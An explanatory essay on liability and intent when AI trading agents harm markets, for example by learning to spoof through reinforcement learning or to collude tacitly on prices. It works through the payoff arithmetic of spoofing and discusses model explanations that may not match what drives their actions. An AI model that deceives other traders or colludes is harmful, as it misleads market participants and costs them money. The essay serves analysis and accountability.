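# Responsibility for harm done by AI agents in markets when nobody intended it

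## AI agents, markets and the harms in question

An AI agent is a software system that chooses and carries out actions towards an objective without a person approving each one. Such agents trade shares and bonds, set prices for sellers and have begun to act for consumers. They can cause harm in a market without anyone having asked them to. Suppose a trading firm gives an agent the objective of maximising trading profit. The agent does well for months, then a compliance officer reviews its orders and finds that it repeatedly places large buy orders shortly before selling and cancels them once the price has risen. Other traders took those orders for real demand and paid too much. Nobody at the firm wanted this or wrote it into the code.

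The firm is fictional, but people who supervise and run trading desks take the behaviour seriously. AFM's *AI in Capital Markets* (2026), a study by the Dutch markets regulator, describes a self-learning algorithm that is trying to sell and learns that placing buy orders improves its price. It keeps placing them because they work, without assessing whether they mislead anyone. FMSB's *AI in Trading* (2026), a review by a standards body for wholesale markets, gives much the same example but calls it conceptually possible rather than saying it has happened. Traders call the practice spoofing, which means placing orders that one intends to cancel before anyone fills them, so that others misread supply or demand. When a person spoofs, an investigator can ask what that person was trying to do, but in the fictional firm the only people to ask were trying to make money honestly.

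### Order books and posted prices

Most shares and futures trade through an order book, a running list of unfilled orders. Orders to buy are bids, orders to sell are offers, and each states a price and a quantity. Suppose the highest bid for a share is $10.00 for 300 shares, followed by bids for 500 at $9.99 and 1,000 at $9.98, while the lowest offer is $10.03. The three-cent gap between the best bid and the best offer is the spread. A trader who sells 800 shares at once fills the first two bids, receives $7,995 and leaves $9.98 as the best bid. That two-cent fall is the price impact of the sale. A market is liquid when traders can buy or sell a lot quickly with little price impact, which requires plenty of unfilled orders close to the current price.

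An order can also move the price before anyone fills it, because other traders read the order book. If a bid for 5,000 shares appears at $9.99, they may conclude that a big buyer has arrived and raise their own bids to $10.02. If the seller of 800 shares placed the large bid, he or she can now sell for $8,016, which is $21 more, and then withdraw it. Nothing in the record marks the withdrawal as improper, since traders cancel orders all day for good reasons, such as news that changes what the share is worth.

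In other markets, such as shops, hotels and fuel stations, sellers post a price and buyers accept or refuse it. Bond dealers also work this way, quoting clients one price to buy and another to sell and earning the difference, called the spread. A pricing agent in such a market adjusts its prices in response to its sales and its rivals' prices. Competition should push prices down towards cost, since a seller who undercuts its rivals gains their customers, but the gain lasts only until the rivals match the cut. AFM warns that algorithms may learn that aggressive cuts merely provoke matching ones, and settle on prices above the competitive level without any agreement or message between the firms. Economists call this tacit collusion. In a dealer market, it widens the spread that clients pay.

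### How an agent comes by its behaviour

The simplest trading programs follow fixed rules, such as selling when the price falls below a limit or splitting a large order into equal parts over the day. If a program like that spoofs, somebody almost certainly wrote a rule that makes it do so, and intent is an ordinary question about what that person meant to do.

In reinforcement learning, nobody writes the rule that the agent follows. The developer, the person or firm that builds or trains the agent, specifies which actions it can take and defines a reward, the number it receives after each action. The agent then learns by trial and error which actions make the reward large over time. In *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, the economist Itay Goldstein considers AI trading new because the algorithms find their own strategies, including some that the people behind them would not have envisioned.

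Goldstein's research group uses a common version called Q-learning. The agent keeps a table with one entry, Q(s,a), for every pair of a state s (what the agent observes about the market and its own holdings) and an action a. The entry estimates the total reward that will follow from taking that action in that state. After each action the agent revises the entry:

Q(s,a) ← (1−α) Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′,a′) ]

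Here r is the reward just received and s′ is the state that follows. The term max Q(s′,a′) is the highest entry in the table for s′ across all available actions a′. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count compared with immediate ones. The learning rate α, also between 0 and 1, is the weight on the new experience, and the previous table entry has weight 1−α.

Take an agent with those 800 shares to sell, whose reward is the number of dollars it gets above what the standing bids would have paid. In its table, plain selling has a value of 12, and "place a large bid, sell, cancel the bid" has a value of 10. On present knowledge it would simply sell. But learning agents also explore: they try actions that do not look best, often at first and less as the table improves. On one such trial the agent places the large bid and earns a reward of 21. Let α be 0.1, let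 γ be 0.9, and let the best entry for the next state be 20. The new value is

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (21 + 0.9 × 20) = 9 + 3.9 = 12.9

The deceptive sequence now ranks above the plain sale, so the agent will choose it the next time it is in that state, unless it is exploring. If further trials turn out the same way, its entry will climb towards 39, while the entry for plain selling, which earns no extra reward, will level off at 18. The extra $21 came from traders who misread the order book, but the formula has no term for where the money came from.

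People give a language model its objective in words. The model, which has already learned from a great deal of text and from further training by its developer, turns the instruction into steps such as looking up a price or sending an order. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) describes how customers of Robinhood, an American retail broker, instruct agents in plain English. An agent told to "Buy $200 of Ford stock" has little to decide, but one with a standing instruction to look for opportunities overnight must decide nearly everything, including which tactics are out of bounds. It makes those decisions using its earlier training, in which the customer had no part. A bad tactic may therefore come from that training rather than from experience in the market.

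### Who stands behind an agent

The developer is one of several parties involved. Another is the deployer, which uses the agent in a market and takes the gains. In a large trading firm, the developer and deployer may be two departments. FMSB wants every agent to have a clear owner of its code and a clear business owner who oversees its use and risk.

In retail trading, the roles are split among more parties. The AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic develop the models, and Robinhood hosts the agents and handles their orders. The customer is the deployer, because they pick a model, write the instruction and keep any profit, but they may have no idea how the agent works. The orders go to a trading venue, such as an exchange, which runs the order book and controls who may use it. AFM points out that agents cannot currently reach the market on their own, because they must go through brokers and the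 venues' access controls. Brokers and venues can therefore refuse an order.

Each of these parties can blame another. Roberts reports Robinhood's view that hosting an agent is not financial advice, and that a customer who relies on one might as well have asked the internet or a friend. The comparison is weak for an agent that trades, because a friend who gives advice does not usually place the order as well. Roberts finds it unclear who would be legally liable. AFM starts from the position that responsibility stays with those who "design, deploy, operate, supervise or otherwise benefit". This prevents anyone from blaming the software, but the list includes the developer, broker and customer without specifying how they should split the cost of any harm.

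### Wrongs and ordinary losses

People and firms lose out in markets all the time, and most of them have no grounds for complaint. A shop that cuts its prices takes trade from the shop next door. A fund that reads a company's accounts more carefully than the seller did buys shares that the seller later regrets selling. Competition works through losses like these, and they are no more wrongful when an AI agent causes them.

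A harm counts as a wrong when the conduct behind it damages the market process that everyone else relies on. Deception gives other traders a false picture of supply, demand or price. Collusion removes the rivalry that protects buyers. Disorderly trading, such as a burst of orders that drives a price far from any sensible value, leaves other people without a usable price. Wrongful conduct can be hard to identify from outside, because the same act, such as cancelling a bid, may be routine or fraudulent depending on its purpose. The answer depends largely on whether the agent profits by misleading other traders or misleads them only as a side effect.

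AFM describes a harder case. A pension fund that buys a large block of shares over several hours creates a pattern of steady buying and slowly rising prices. An adaptive algorithm may learn to recognise this pattern, buy ahead of the fund and push the price up before the fund has finished. If that adds one cent to the price of each of a million shares, the fund pays $10,000 more. Yet the algorithm used no inside information and sent no false signal, so any single trade looks like an ordinary loss to a competitor.

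AFM worries that algorithms might do this consistently enough to move trading costs away from "ordinary competitive dynamics". Large investors would then move to less transparent venues, and public prices would carry less information. That may be a good reason to change how markets work, but it is a poor reason to call the deployer a wrongdoer. AFM itself asks for more discussion and does not reach a verdict.

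A similar problem can arise with liquidity. FMSB imagines two dealers whose learning agents quote prices in the same corporate bonds. If both agents respond to the same signal by withdrawing their quotes, the price can move sharply, even though either withdrawal alone might have gone unnoticed.

### How far firms and consumers use agents in late 2026

In *Agents of change*, a speech given in June, Bank of England deputy governor Breeden (2026) said that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk operational tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. Breeden's evidence is a February review by FMSB based on discussions with its own members, so it is the industry's description of itself and is ten months old. According to the review, AI mostly sits in modules of larger trading systems, where it forecasts prices or recommends venues, and human traders supervise the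 whole system and can intervene. FMSB did not believe firms were using generative AI, which includes language models, in direct trading.

A system under this sort of supervision can still do a great deal on its own. A trader who watches the system and can stop it does not approve each order, and a supervised system that adjusts its own quotes by reinforcement learning is still an AI agent. AFM likewise reports that fully autonomous trading by agents is not widespread, but cites its 2023 finding that machine learning is widely used in algorithmic trading.

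The best count of AI uses comes from ESMA's *AI adoption and trends in securities markets* (2026). ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, and national authorities surveyed 728 firms in the third quarter of 2025. Of the 836 uses that firms reported, ten were in algorithmic trading and three in high-frequency trading. Agents accounted for 17% of uses, and 5% ran with high autonomy.

These figures probably understate the use of the agents that matter most for market harm. ESMA defines agents as language models with access to tools, which excludes trading systems trained only by reinforcement learning. The survey was voluntary and asked each firm for at most three main uses (Chmiel, 2026, *Finance Firms Keep 87% of AI Use Cases Internal*). Portugal and Malta supplied 319 of the responses, but eight came from the Netherlands, where several of Europe's largest electronic trading firms have their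 headquarters.

Opinion within the industry is divided. Traders expect to keep their jobs for a while, citing the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships, though they have an obvious stake in that prediction. *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) reported their views in November in the trade publication Risk.net. Another Risk.net report, *AI could shrink trader roles*, describes senior managers who are still considering whether eight agents, an AI engineer and a risk manager might replace ten traders.

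Retail brokers have moved faster. *Claude Powers Nine of Ten Broker AI Agents* (Chmiel, 2026) counts at least ten brokers and platform vendors that connected agents to live customer accounts between January and June 2026. Some let the agent only view the account, others require the customer to approve each order, and the most permissive let the agent trade on its own in a separate account.

At Robinhood, approval of each trade is on by default, but the customer can switch it off. Robinhood (2026) announced in September that more than 150,000 customers had opened accounts for agents since May, and that agents were using its tools almost 30 million times a day. Roberts describes these uses as transactions, but the tools also supply market data, so the number of trades is presumably much smaller. By late October, customers held just over $250 million in these accounts, less than 0.1% of the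 nearly $400 billion on the whole platform, according to the Chinese-language transcript of Robinhood's results call in 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026).

Agents that act for shoppers are newer still. In June, Breeden observed that consumers and merchants mainly used agents for recommendations and that people still carried out the transactions. On 24 November, Meta launched Muse, a personal AI agent, in the United Kingdom. The British consumer and competition authority expects similar products within months (CMA 2026). It told suppliers that customers must be able to easily control what an agent does for them, and that the terms should contain no surprises about who is responsible if something goes wrong.

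All these counts depend on what firms choose to disclose. Goldstein points out that researchers have no data on which market participants rely on which algorithms. This is one reason Goldstein's group studies learning agents in simulated markets.

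## What it means for an agent to intend an effect

An action has many effects, and the person acting usually cares about only a few. Lawyers and philosophers sort effects by their role in the decision. A person may act to cause an effect, expect and accept it, or risk it. Much the same sorting works for an AI agent, and most of it does not depend on whether the agent has a mind.

### The kinds of intention

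The basic distinction between direct and oblique intention goes back to the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham's *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). Bentham called a consequence directly intentional if the prospect of producing it helped lead the person to act. He called it obliquely intentional if the person thought it likely but the prospect of it played no part in the decision.

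Bentham's example is the death of King William II of England, whom Sir Walter Tyrrel shot during a stag hunt. If Tyrrel aimed at the stag, saw that he was just as likely to kill the king, and shot anyway, the king's death was obliquely intentional. If he shot the king out of hatred, the death was directly intentional and also his ultimate aim. If he shot the king to rob the body, the death was still directly intentional, but it was only a means to the loot.

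Criminal lawyers have since narrowed oblique intention and distinguished it from two lesser kinds of fault. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, collects the definitions from English law and from the Model Penal Code, a template that many American states have adapted:

- Direct intention: the person acts in order to bring about the result, either for its own sake or as a necessary step towards something else. The result need not be pleasant or likely. An assassin who tries a very long shot and hits still intends the death.
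- Oblique intention: the person acts for some other purpose but knows that the result is practically certain to follow.
- Recklessness: the person knows of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and takes it anyway, in a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave.
- Negligence: the person may not notice the risk, but ought to have noticed it.

Tyrrel, who was aiming at the stag, would probably count as reckless today because he saw a serious risk that he would kill the king but was far from certain that he would.

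The textbook case of oblique intention is a man who puts a bomb on his own aircraft to collect the insurance. He does not want to kill the passengers, but he knows that they will die if the bomb explodes. In England that can be enough for murder. If the bomb is unreliable, the deaths are no longer practically certain, so he might escape liability. To cover such cases, the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, drafted a definition of intention based on what the person knows will happen if the plan succeeds.

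Automation makes practical certainty harder to judge. Ashton notes that a tiny chance of harm can grow large when a system acts many times. Suppose each order that a trading agent places has a 1 in 10,000 chance of setting off a harmful price jump, independently of the others. Over 10,000 orders, the chance of at least one jump is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%. Over 100,000 orders, it is more than 99.99%. A deployer who knew these figures could be practically certain that a month of trading at that volume would cause a jump, even though no single order was likely to. The deployer decides whether to run the agent, not whether to place each order, so the month seems the better unit for judging what the deployer foresaw.

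### Double effect

English law can treat the aircraft owner as a murderer whether he wanted the deaths or merely knew they would follow. The doctrine of double effect, which has a long tradition in ethics, gives this difference more weight. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) summarises the doctrine as permitting an action with a good and a bad effect if the good outweighs the bad and the person intends the good effect but does not intend the bad one, either as an end or as a means.

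Philosophers test the doctrine with trolley cases. A runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can pull a lever to send it down a side track, where it will kill one man. Most people think pulling the lever is reasonable. In a variant called the loop, the side track rejoins the main track before it reaches the five, and only the collision with the man will stop the trolley. Pulling the lever still kills one person and saves five, but people typically judge it less permissible. The rescue now depends on hitting the man, whereas in the original case it would work just as well if he were not there.

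People who hold the doctrine usually give two reasons why this matters. The first is that harming people as a means treats them as things to be used in someone else's plan. The second is that anyone whose plan depends on a harm has to make sure it happens. If the man on the loop began to climb off the track, the bystander would have a reason to stop him, whereas in the original case the bystander would be glad if the man escaped.

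The distinction between intended harm and side effects helps to predict what an agent will do next, even if nobody is to blame for what it has already done. Critics reply that the victim is equally dead either way, and that the bystander's reasons bear on the bystander's character rather than on whether to pull the lever. This objection looks stronger still when the actor is software, which has no character to assess. But the point about making sure of the harm applies fairly well to software. If other traders stop reacting to an agent's misleading orders, and the agent profits only from their reactions, further training will favour larger or better-timed orders that fool them again. Training puts no such pressure on an agent that misleads people only as a side effect.

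### The counterfactual test

Bentham's question about what led a person to act is hard to answer by looking at the act. A counterfactual test makes it more tractable:

1. Pick an action, one of its effects, and whatever the agent would otherwise have done.
2. Cut the causal path from the action to the effect. That is, imagine that the effect no longer depends on the action, while everything else stays the same.
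3. Ask whether the agent would still act in the same way.
4. If it would act differently, the effect is either its end or a means to its end. If it would act in the same way, the effect is a side effect.

One can test whether an agent intends an effect by asking whether it would still act if the action failed to produce the effect, or if the effect were going to happen whatever the agent did. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) uses the second test. Alice waters her plants so that they grow, and she would no longer want to water them if they were certain to grow anyway. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would still start the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, but not if the insurer were going to pay him regardless. He therefore intends the payment, and the loss of the car is a side effect.

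Suppose a pension fund sells a large block of shares to pay pensions. The sale pushes the price down, and other holders of the share lose money. If buyers could absorb the whole block without any fall in the price, the fund would still sell and would be better off, so the fall is a side effect. The spoofing agent at the fictional trading firm is different. If other traders could not see its large bid, the bid would only create a risk of buying shares the agent has no use for. The agent would then not place the bid, so the movement in other traders' quotes is a means.

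Deceiving other traders is part of that agent's plan. The agent needs them to believe that somebody wants to buy a lot of shares, because that belief makes them raise their bids. It also needs to avoid buying those shares, so it cancels its orders. The plan therefore requires the other traders to have a false belief about demand. A defender of the agent can't argue that it needs only the higher bids and that the deception is a side effect.

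The test goes wrong when an agent has two reasons to act and either would be enough. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine that Louis plants a bomb because he wants both Rufus and Sibella dead. He would still plant it if it could kill only one of them, so asking about each death separately gives the absurd result that he intended neither. The same can happen when a dealer places a bid that props up the price and that the dealer would also be glad to have filled. The dealer would place it even if it didn't affect the price, or even if nobody could fill it. The remedy is to consider removing several effects at once, and to look for the smallest set whose removal changes the decision.

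### A definition in symbols

Halpern, a computer scientist, and Kleiman-Weiner, a cognitive scientist, turned this into a formal definition. Under it, an agent either intends an outcome or does not, but blameworthiness comes in degrees. They measure blameworthiness as a number between 0 and 1 that depends on how much the action raised the probability of the outcome and how much the agent would have had to sacrifice to do something else.

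Suppose an agent does a when it could have done a′. Let EU stand for expected utility, the average value of the results to the agent, weighted by how probable it thinks they are. Let O be a set of outcomes, and let O_a be the values those outcomes take if the agent does a. The agent intends to affect everything in O if

(1) EU(a) ≤ EU(a′, with O set to O_a), and

(2) no smaller part of O satisfies (1).

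Under condition 1, the agent would get the outcomes in O even without choosing a. If a′ is then at least as good as a, those outcomes were reason enough to choose a. Condition 2 excludes any outcomes that merely accompanied them.

*Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (Ashton, 2021) applies the definition to the aircraft owner, who can either plant the bomb or go shopping. The payout is worth 100 to him and shopping is worth 1. If the deaths are worth −10 and the bomb is certain to explode and bring the payout, planting it is worth 100 − 10 = 90. The test for each possible O is whether going shopping would be worth at least 90.

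| What the owner gets without planting the bomb | Value of going shopping | At least 90? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | No |
| The payout | 1 + 100 = 101 | Yes |
| The explosion, which brings the payout and the deaths | 1 + 100 − 10 = 91 | Yes |
| The deaths alone | 1 − 10 = −9 | No |
| The payout and the deaths | 1 + 100 − 10 = 91 | Yes, but the payout alone was enough |

The owner therefore intends the payout as his end and the explosion as a means, but does not intend the deaths. If he valued the deaths at +10, planting the bomb would be worth 110. The payout alone would be worth only 101, so the deaths would count as intended too.

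Ashton objects that a criminal court could not let the owner off so lightly, and adds a definition of oblique intention. It applies to an outcome e outside the set that the agent directly intends. With P for the agent's own estimate of probability, s for the success of its plan and C for a threshold, the agent obliquely intends e if

P(e given a) > C, or P(e given a and s) > C.

A threshold close to 1 matches the legal idea of practical certainty. Suppose the bomb has a 1.5% chance of exploding. The first probability is only 0.015, but the second is 1, because the owner cannot collect unless the aircraft blows up with everyone on board. Neither formula includes what the agent values, so oblique intention is easier to establish in software, provided that the software makes predictions and somebody can read them.

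A pension fund that sells a large holding of shares obliquely intends the resulting fall in the share price, because it knows that a fall is practically certain. This is not a concern, because the sale is genuine and the lower price gives other traders accurate information about supply. Oblique intention matters only when people have a duty not to cause the effect.

Ashton's own definition of direct intention works less well for the fund. It requires that the agent had a choice, could observe the result, could foresee causing it, and aimed at it. But Ashton lets an investigator infer the aim from the fact that some other action was less likely to cause the result. Keeping the shares would have been less likely to lower the price, so the definition, read literally, implies that the fund directly intended the fall, and it no longer separates means from side effects. Ashton defends the clause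 as a description of how courts infer purpose from conduct. That is fair for a man who fires a loaded gun at somebody's head, but it is a poor rule for markets, where nearly every large trade moves the price and the trader could nearly always have chosen not to trade.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition has a different weakness. Whether an agent intends an effect depends on how somebody lists the outcomes. In the loop case, the bystander intends the man's death if "the trolley hits the man" and "the man dies" are one entry, but only the collision if they are separate entries. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that intention depends on the model of the situation. In a dispute over a trading agent, the two sides' experts would probably list the outcomes differently, and a court would have to ask which effects anyone could realistically separate.

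Both formal accounts also depend on what the agent values and believes, which may be impossible to determine for a large neural network. Ward and colleagues offer a version that uses only the agent's behaviour. An investigator changes the agent's surroundings so that a given outcome is already guaranteed, then observes whether the agent acts differently. They prove that this test agrees with a definition based on the agent's beliefs and values if the agent always chooses the best available action, however its surroundings are changed, and switches actions only when the new one is strictly better. Real systems meet that condition only roughly. The account also covers only direct intention, so under it the aircraft owner would not count as intending the deaths.

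### Three views of intent in AI agents

One can run such a test on software, but people disagree about whether the result should be called "intent" and whether it should matter in law.

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, think that the law should stop looking for intentions in current AI programs because these programs have none of the human kind. If a language model invents a criminal record for somebody, they see no point in asking whether it acted with malice. They think the model is more like a badly designed product than a careless journalist. Their best argument is that the law often asks about states of mind to protect human liberty, since people who fear that a court will misjudge them may stop saying or doing useful things. A program has no liberty to protect and cannot be frightened into silence, so the law can judge the people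 who build and use it by an objective standard such as reasonable care.

I think this argument is weaker for markets than for defamation. The firm that runs a program can fear liability even though the program can't. Dealers post and cancel quotes all day, and some of those quotes will mislead somebody. A rule that ignored the purpose of a cancelled order could lead honest dealers to quote less. Ashton cites a similar point about private lawsuits over economic harm, where the law requires a high degree of intent to avoid catching acceptable business practice.

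Ayres and Balkin would keep intent where the law requires it, but they would presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. In 1960, English judges applied a similar rule to people, treating the natural consequences of an act as intended. The law soon abandoned that rule because it made murder harder to distinguish from manslaughter. For trading agents, the presumption would make a dealer's ordinary cancellations harder to distinguish from spoofing.

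The opposing view is that functional intent is real and that investigators can test for it. Gervais and Nay argue in *The Phantom Agent* (2026) that legal intent has never been simply a description of someone's mental state. In a 1954 American case, a man signed an agreement to sell his farm and later said it had been a joke. The court enforced the agreement because his words and conduct had reasonably conveyed that he meant it. Courts also convict companies, which have no minds, of crimes that require intent. If intent is a tool for assigning responsibility, the law can apply it to software for particular purposes without treating the software as conscious or as a legal person.

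Gervais and Nay support this with two experiments. They report evidence that AI agents keep pursuing an objective through a series of failures and come up with negotiating strategies that nobody programmed. These findings make it harder to describe an agent as a passive tool, but persistence alone does not show which effects an agent depends on. To find that out, an investigator still has to cut a causal path and see what changes.

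The usual complaint against functional intent is that too many systems qualify as having it. Ward and colleagues concede that their behavioural definition could cover a very broad range of systems. A thermostat, for example, stops heating a room that is already warm, so in this thin sense it intends the warmth. This breadth would be a serious problem if functional intent were meant to justify punishment. It matters less if the aim is to find out whether a cancelled order was placed to mislead, because that is a question about how the system works.

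On a third view, only the intent of the people behind the system counts. *Quoine v B2C2*, decided by the Singapore Court of Appeal in 2020, illustrates this approach. B2C2 traded cryptocurrency by algorithm on an exchange that Quoine ran. Its programmer had set an extreme fallback price for times when market data was unavailable. Nine months later, a fault at Quoine cut off the data, and other customers' accounts traded with B2C2 at about 250 times the going rate. Quoine cancelled the trades, arguing that B2C2 knew or should have known they rested on a mistake. The court asked what the programmer knew when writing the code, because the algorithm always gave the same output for the same input. It could not establish that the programmer knew only a mistaken trader would ever accept the price, so Quoine lost.

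This approach is sensible for a program whose author wrote every rule. If the program learned its strategy, however, an investigator may find that nobody had thought of the tactic when the developer finished the code. An AI agent also sometimes has no identifiable human who acts for it. Shruti Rajagopalan, in a paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), points out that nonhuman legal persons, from Roman associations to companies, Hindu idols and rivers, have always acted through human officeholders. The law can find, question, prosecute and replace those officeholders.

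Only the people behind an agent can pay or go to prison, and both Ayres and Balkin and Gervais and Nay want responsibility to end up with people or firms. Functional intent is useful in practice because testing for it changes what people know. Before the compliance officer at the fictional trading firm looks at the orders, perhaps nobody there knows what the agent is doing. Once a test shows that the agent profits from misleading other traders, managers who read the result and leave the agent running are practically certain of what will follow, so they have an oblique intention of their own. If they refuse to look, a court may treat this wilful blindness as equivalent to knowledge. Ashton suggests that a workable definition of intent for algorithms would make it harder for owners to plead ignorance. This seems right to me, and it does not require blaming the software.

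### A policy learned by trial and error

It is hard to say whether an agent trained by Q-learning intends an effect. Its table of values contains no model of other traders or what they believe. The first time it places the large bid, it is exploring, and Ashton doubts that an agent intends the results of an action it takes to find out what the results are. Later it chooses the bid because the bid has a high value in the table, but the system still does not predict that other traders will misread the order book.

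Ashton's definitions depend on what the agent itself foresees, so this looks like a reason to deny intent. Ashton is not so sure, because the rewards of later states feed back into the values of earlier actions, which amounts to an implicit plan. The behavioural test avoids this difficulty, but it must be run carefully. If an investigator puts the finished agent in a simulated market where nobody reacts to its bids and it keeps placing them, that proves little about intent, because the agent may only be following a table it can no longer revise.

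The more informative experiment is to let the agent keep learning in the simulated market, or to train a new copy there. If the large bids earn nothing extra and cost a little, their learned value will fall below that of a plain sale and the agent will stop using them. That would show that the agent had learned to make the bids because of how other traders reacted to them. This is evidence about what the training selected for, which is arguably all that "acting for a reason" can mean in so simple a system. I would call it functional intent, but it is also reasonable to reserve the term for agents that can predict the effects of their actions.

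Retraining can also expose faulty learning. Ward and colleagues discuss an agent that learned to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player must collect a coin while avoiding obstacles. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When experimenters put it directly in front of the agent, the agent still went on to the end of the level. It had learned to go right, but not in order to get the coin. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, changed its route when the coin was moved.

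A trading agent could learn to mislead people because of a coincidence in its training data. If prices happened to rise whenever it placed large bids, for reasons unrelated to the bids, it might keep placing them in a live market and mislead people there. It would learn the same habit if it were retrained on the same data with its bids no longer able to affect other traders' quotes. So misleading people is not a means for this agent. It is not an ordinary side effect either, because the bids don't benefit the agent in any other way. The victims lose as much as they would to an agent that profits from deception, but the remedy is better training data rather than a different reward or a firm limit on what the agent may do.

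### A model that writes down its reasons

Intent seems easier to identify in language models, because they can explain their behavior in words. Ward and colleagues told GPT-4, now several generations old, to make a user say "banana". When asked about breakfast, it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user mentioned a banana first, but continued if the user mentioned an apple. In another version, the researchers told it that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", and asked it to write out its reasoning. It wrote that it needed to get the user to say "monkey" first, and once the user had done so, it tried to get them to say "banana".

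Here the written reason and the behaviour agree, and the behaviour makes the reason believable. Without the changed conversations, the sentence about the monkey would only show that GPT-4 could describe a sensible plan. But a handful of demonstrations on a toy task, where the model had no motive to hide anything, do not show how often written reasons match what drives a choice when the stakes are higher.

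Another demonstration shows how hard the test can be to interpret. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Taken at face value, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives, since it stopped helping once the user had the knowledge. Ward and colleagues offer two readings. Perhaps the model did not connect the text with C-4 until the added sentence named it, in which case the test is wrong and the model had no such intention. Or perhaps it recognized the instructions from the start, and the added sentence made avoiding harm outweigh being helpful. In that case the test may be right, and the model may have intended to teach the user. On either reading, the added sentence did more than tell the model that the user already had the knowledge.

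An investigator who tells a trading agent that "other traders will ignore this order" runs into the same problem. The agent may drop the order because it is now useless, or because the statement made the order look like manipulation. It would be better to alter the simulated market so that other traders don't react to the order, and let the agent discover this from prices. If the agent wrote that it was bidding to buy shares, but stops bidding once its bids no longer affect other traders, the written reason was wrong or at least incomplete.

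The model need not be lying in such a case. It learned to produce explanations partly from text in which people justify themselves, and its training may have rewarded explanations that readers found acceptable. Neither guarantees that the explanation drives the action. Researchers can test whether it does by replacing the written reasoning with a different rationale before the model acts. If the model places the same order regardless of the rationale, the written reasoning probably did not cause the order.

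Courts have always had to infer people's intent from outward evidence. In an English murder trial that Ashton quotes, the judge told the jury that "you cannot take the top of a man's head off" and look at his intent, so they had to go by what he did, what he said and the circumstances. A model's written reasoning is comparable to what a defendant said. An innocent explanation should count for little if tests show that the agent's orders don't fit it. A note that a bid "will make others think there is demand" should count for more, because it shows that the system predicted the effect, even if it doesn't show why the agent placed the bid. If someone at the firm read the note before the order went out, that person also foresaw the effect.

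## How an agent learns to mislead other traders

Whether a learning agent starts placing false orders depends on how often they work and how much it loses when they fail. Researchers have had simulated agents seek profit in artificial markets, and several ended up exploiting other traders' mistaken beliefs. The strength of the evidence varies widely between experiments.

### The arithmetic of a false order

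Suppose the agent at the fictional trading firm has to buy 1,000 shares, and the price is $10.00. It can buy them right away, or it can first place an order to sell 5,000 shares, buy its 1,000 once the price has dropped, and then cancel the sell order.

With probability 0.7, other traders take the sell order for real supply and the price falls by 2 cents, which saves the agent $20. The expected saving is 0.7 × $20 = $14. With probability 0.02, somebody buys the 5,000 shares before the agent can cancel the order, and the agent has to buy them back for 4 cents more per share, which costs $200. The expected cost is 0.02 × $200 = $4. The false order therefore gains the agent $10 on average, which is enough for a learner with no concept of deceit to adopt it.

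If other traders ignored the sell order, the tactic would lose $4 on average, so the false signal is the means by which the agent profits. The accidental sale is only a side effect, and the agent would do better without it. The tactic breaks even if it fools them one time in five (0.2 × $20 = $4), so it can fail most of the time and still be worth using.

The agent's results vary more than these averages suggest. Most attempts gain $20 or nothing, and about one in 50 loses $200. There is an 82% chance that the first ten attempts include no accident, in which case the tactic will probably look better than it is. An accident makes it look worse than it is. Suppose the agent has correctly learned that the false order is worth $10, and it gives each new result a weight of 0.1. After one $200 loss, its estimate becomes 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200 = −$11. The agent now ranks the false order below an honest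 purchase and stops using it until it happens to explore again.

Two copies of the same agent could therefore finish the same week with one spoofing and the other trading honestly. The developer gave both the same objective, and the honest copy understands honesty no better than the other; its attempts to cheat just happened to fail. A compliance officer can therefore infer little from a few clean weeks about what an agent will do later.

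### Spoofing as the best move on a grid

*Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015), an early formal model of this incentive, describes a trader in a rising market who wants to own more of two futures contracts. The trader's possible holdings form a grid two squares high and three wide. Moving up means buying one kind of contract, moving right means buying the other, and the goal is the top right corner. The trader cannot enter the top middle square because too few people are selling. A false sell order draws in sellers and moves the obstacle to the bottom middle square.

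A trader in the top left corner has two ways to reach the goal. The honest one goes around the obstacle in four steps: down, right, right and up. The deceptive one goes straight across in two. Each step costs 1 in transaction costs, and rewards lose 5% of their value for every step of delay. Reaching the goal brings a reward of 1. If the trader goes on receiving that reward at every later step, arrival is worth 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20. The two routes are then worth:

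Honest: 0.95⁴ × 20 − (1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³) = 16.29 − 3.71 = 12.58

Deceptive: 0.95² × 20 − (1 + 0.95) = 18.05 − 1.95 = 16.10

The false order is worth 3.52 more, so a fine slightly above that should stop it. Martínez-Miranda and colleagues raised the penalty for a manipulative action by 3.53, from 1 to 4.53, and only honest actions remained optimal anywhere on the grid. They also made the trick unreliable, so that the obstacle moved half the time or one time in ten, but this worked less well, and false orders were still among the best choices in several squares. In most squares, though, an honest order had been just as good from the start, and the deception made a real difference in the top left corner.

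The same paper models pinging, which it treats as controversial but legal. A fast trader places orders and cancels them almost at once to find large orders that the book does not display. In the model, pinging too was often the most profitable choice until the cost went up. The calculation includes only costs and rewards, so a tactic's illegality has no effect unless someone assigns it a cost.

The fine works well on the grid because it is included in the trader's calculation every time. In a live market, somebody has to notice the false order first. If the authorities caught one false order in a thousand, the fine would have to exceed $10,000 to outweigh the $10 gain in the share example. Even then, a penalty that the firm pays two years later does not change the agent's learned values unless the developer includes it in the reward.

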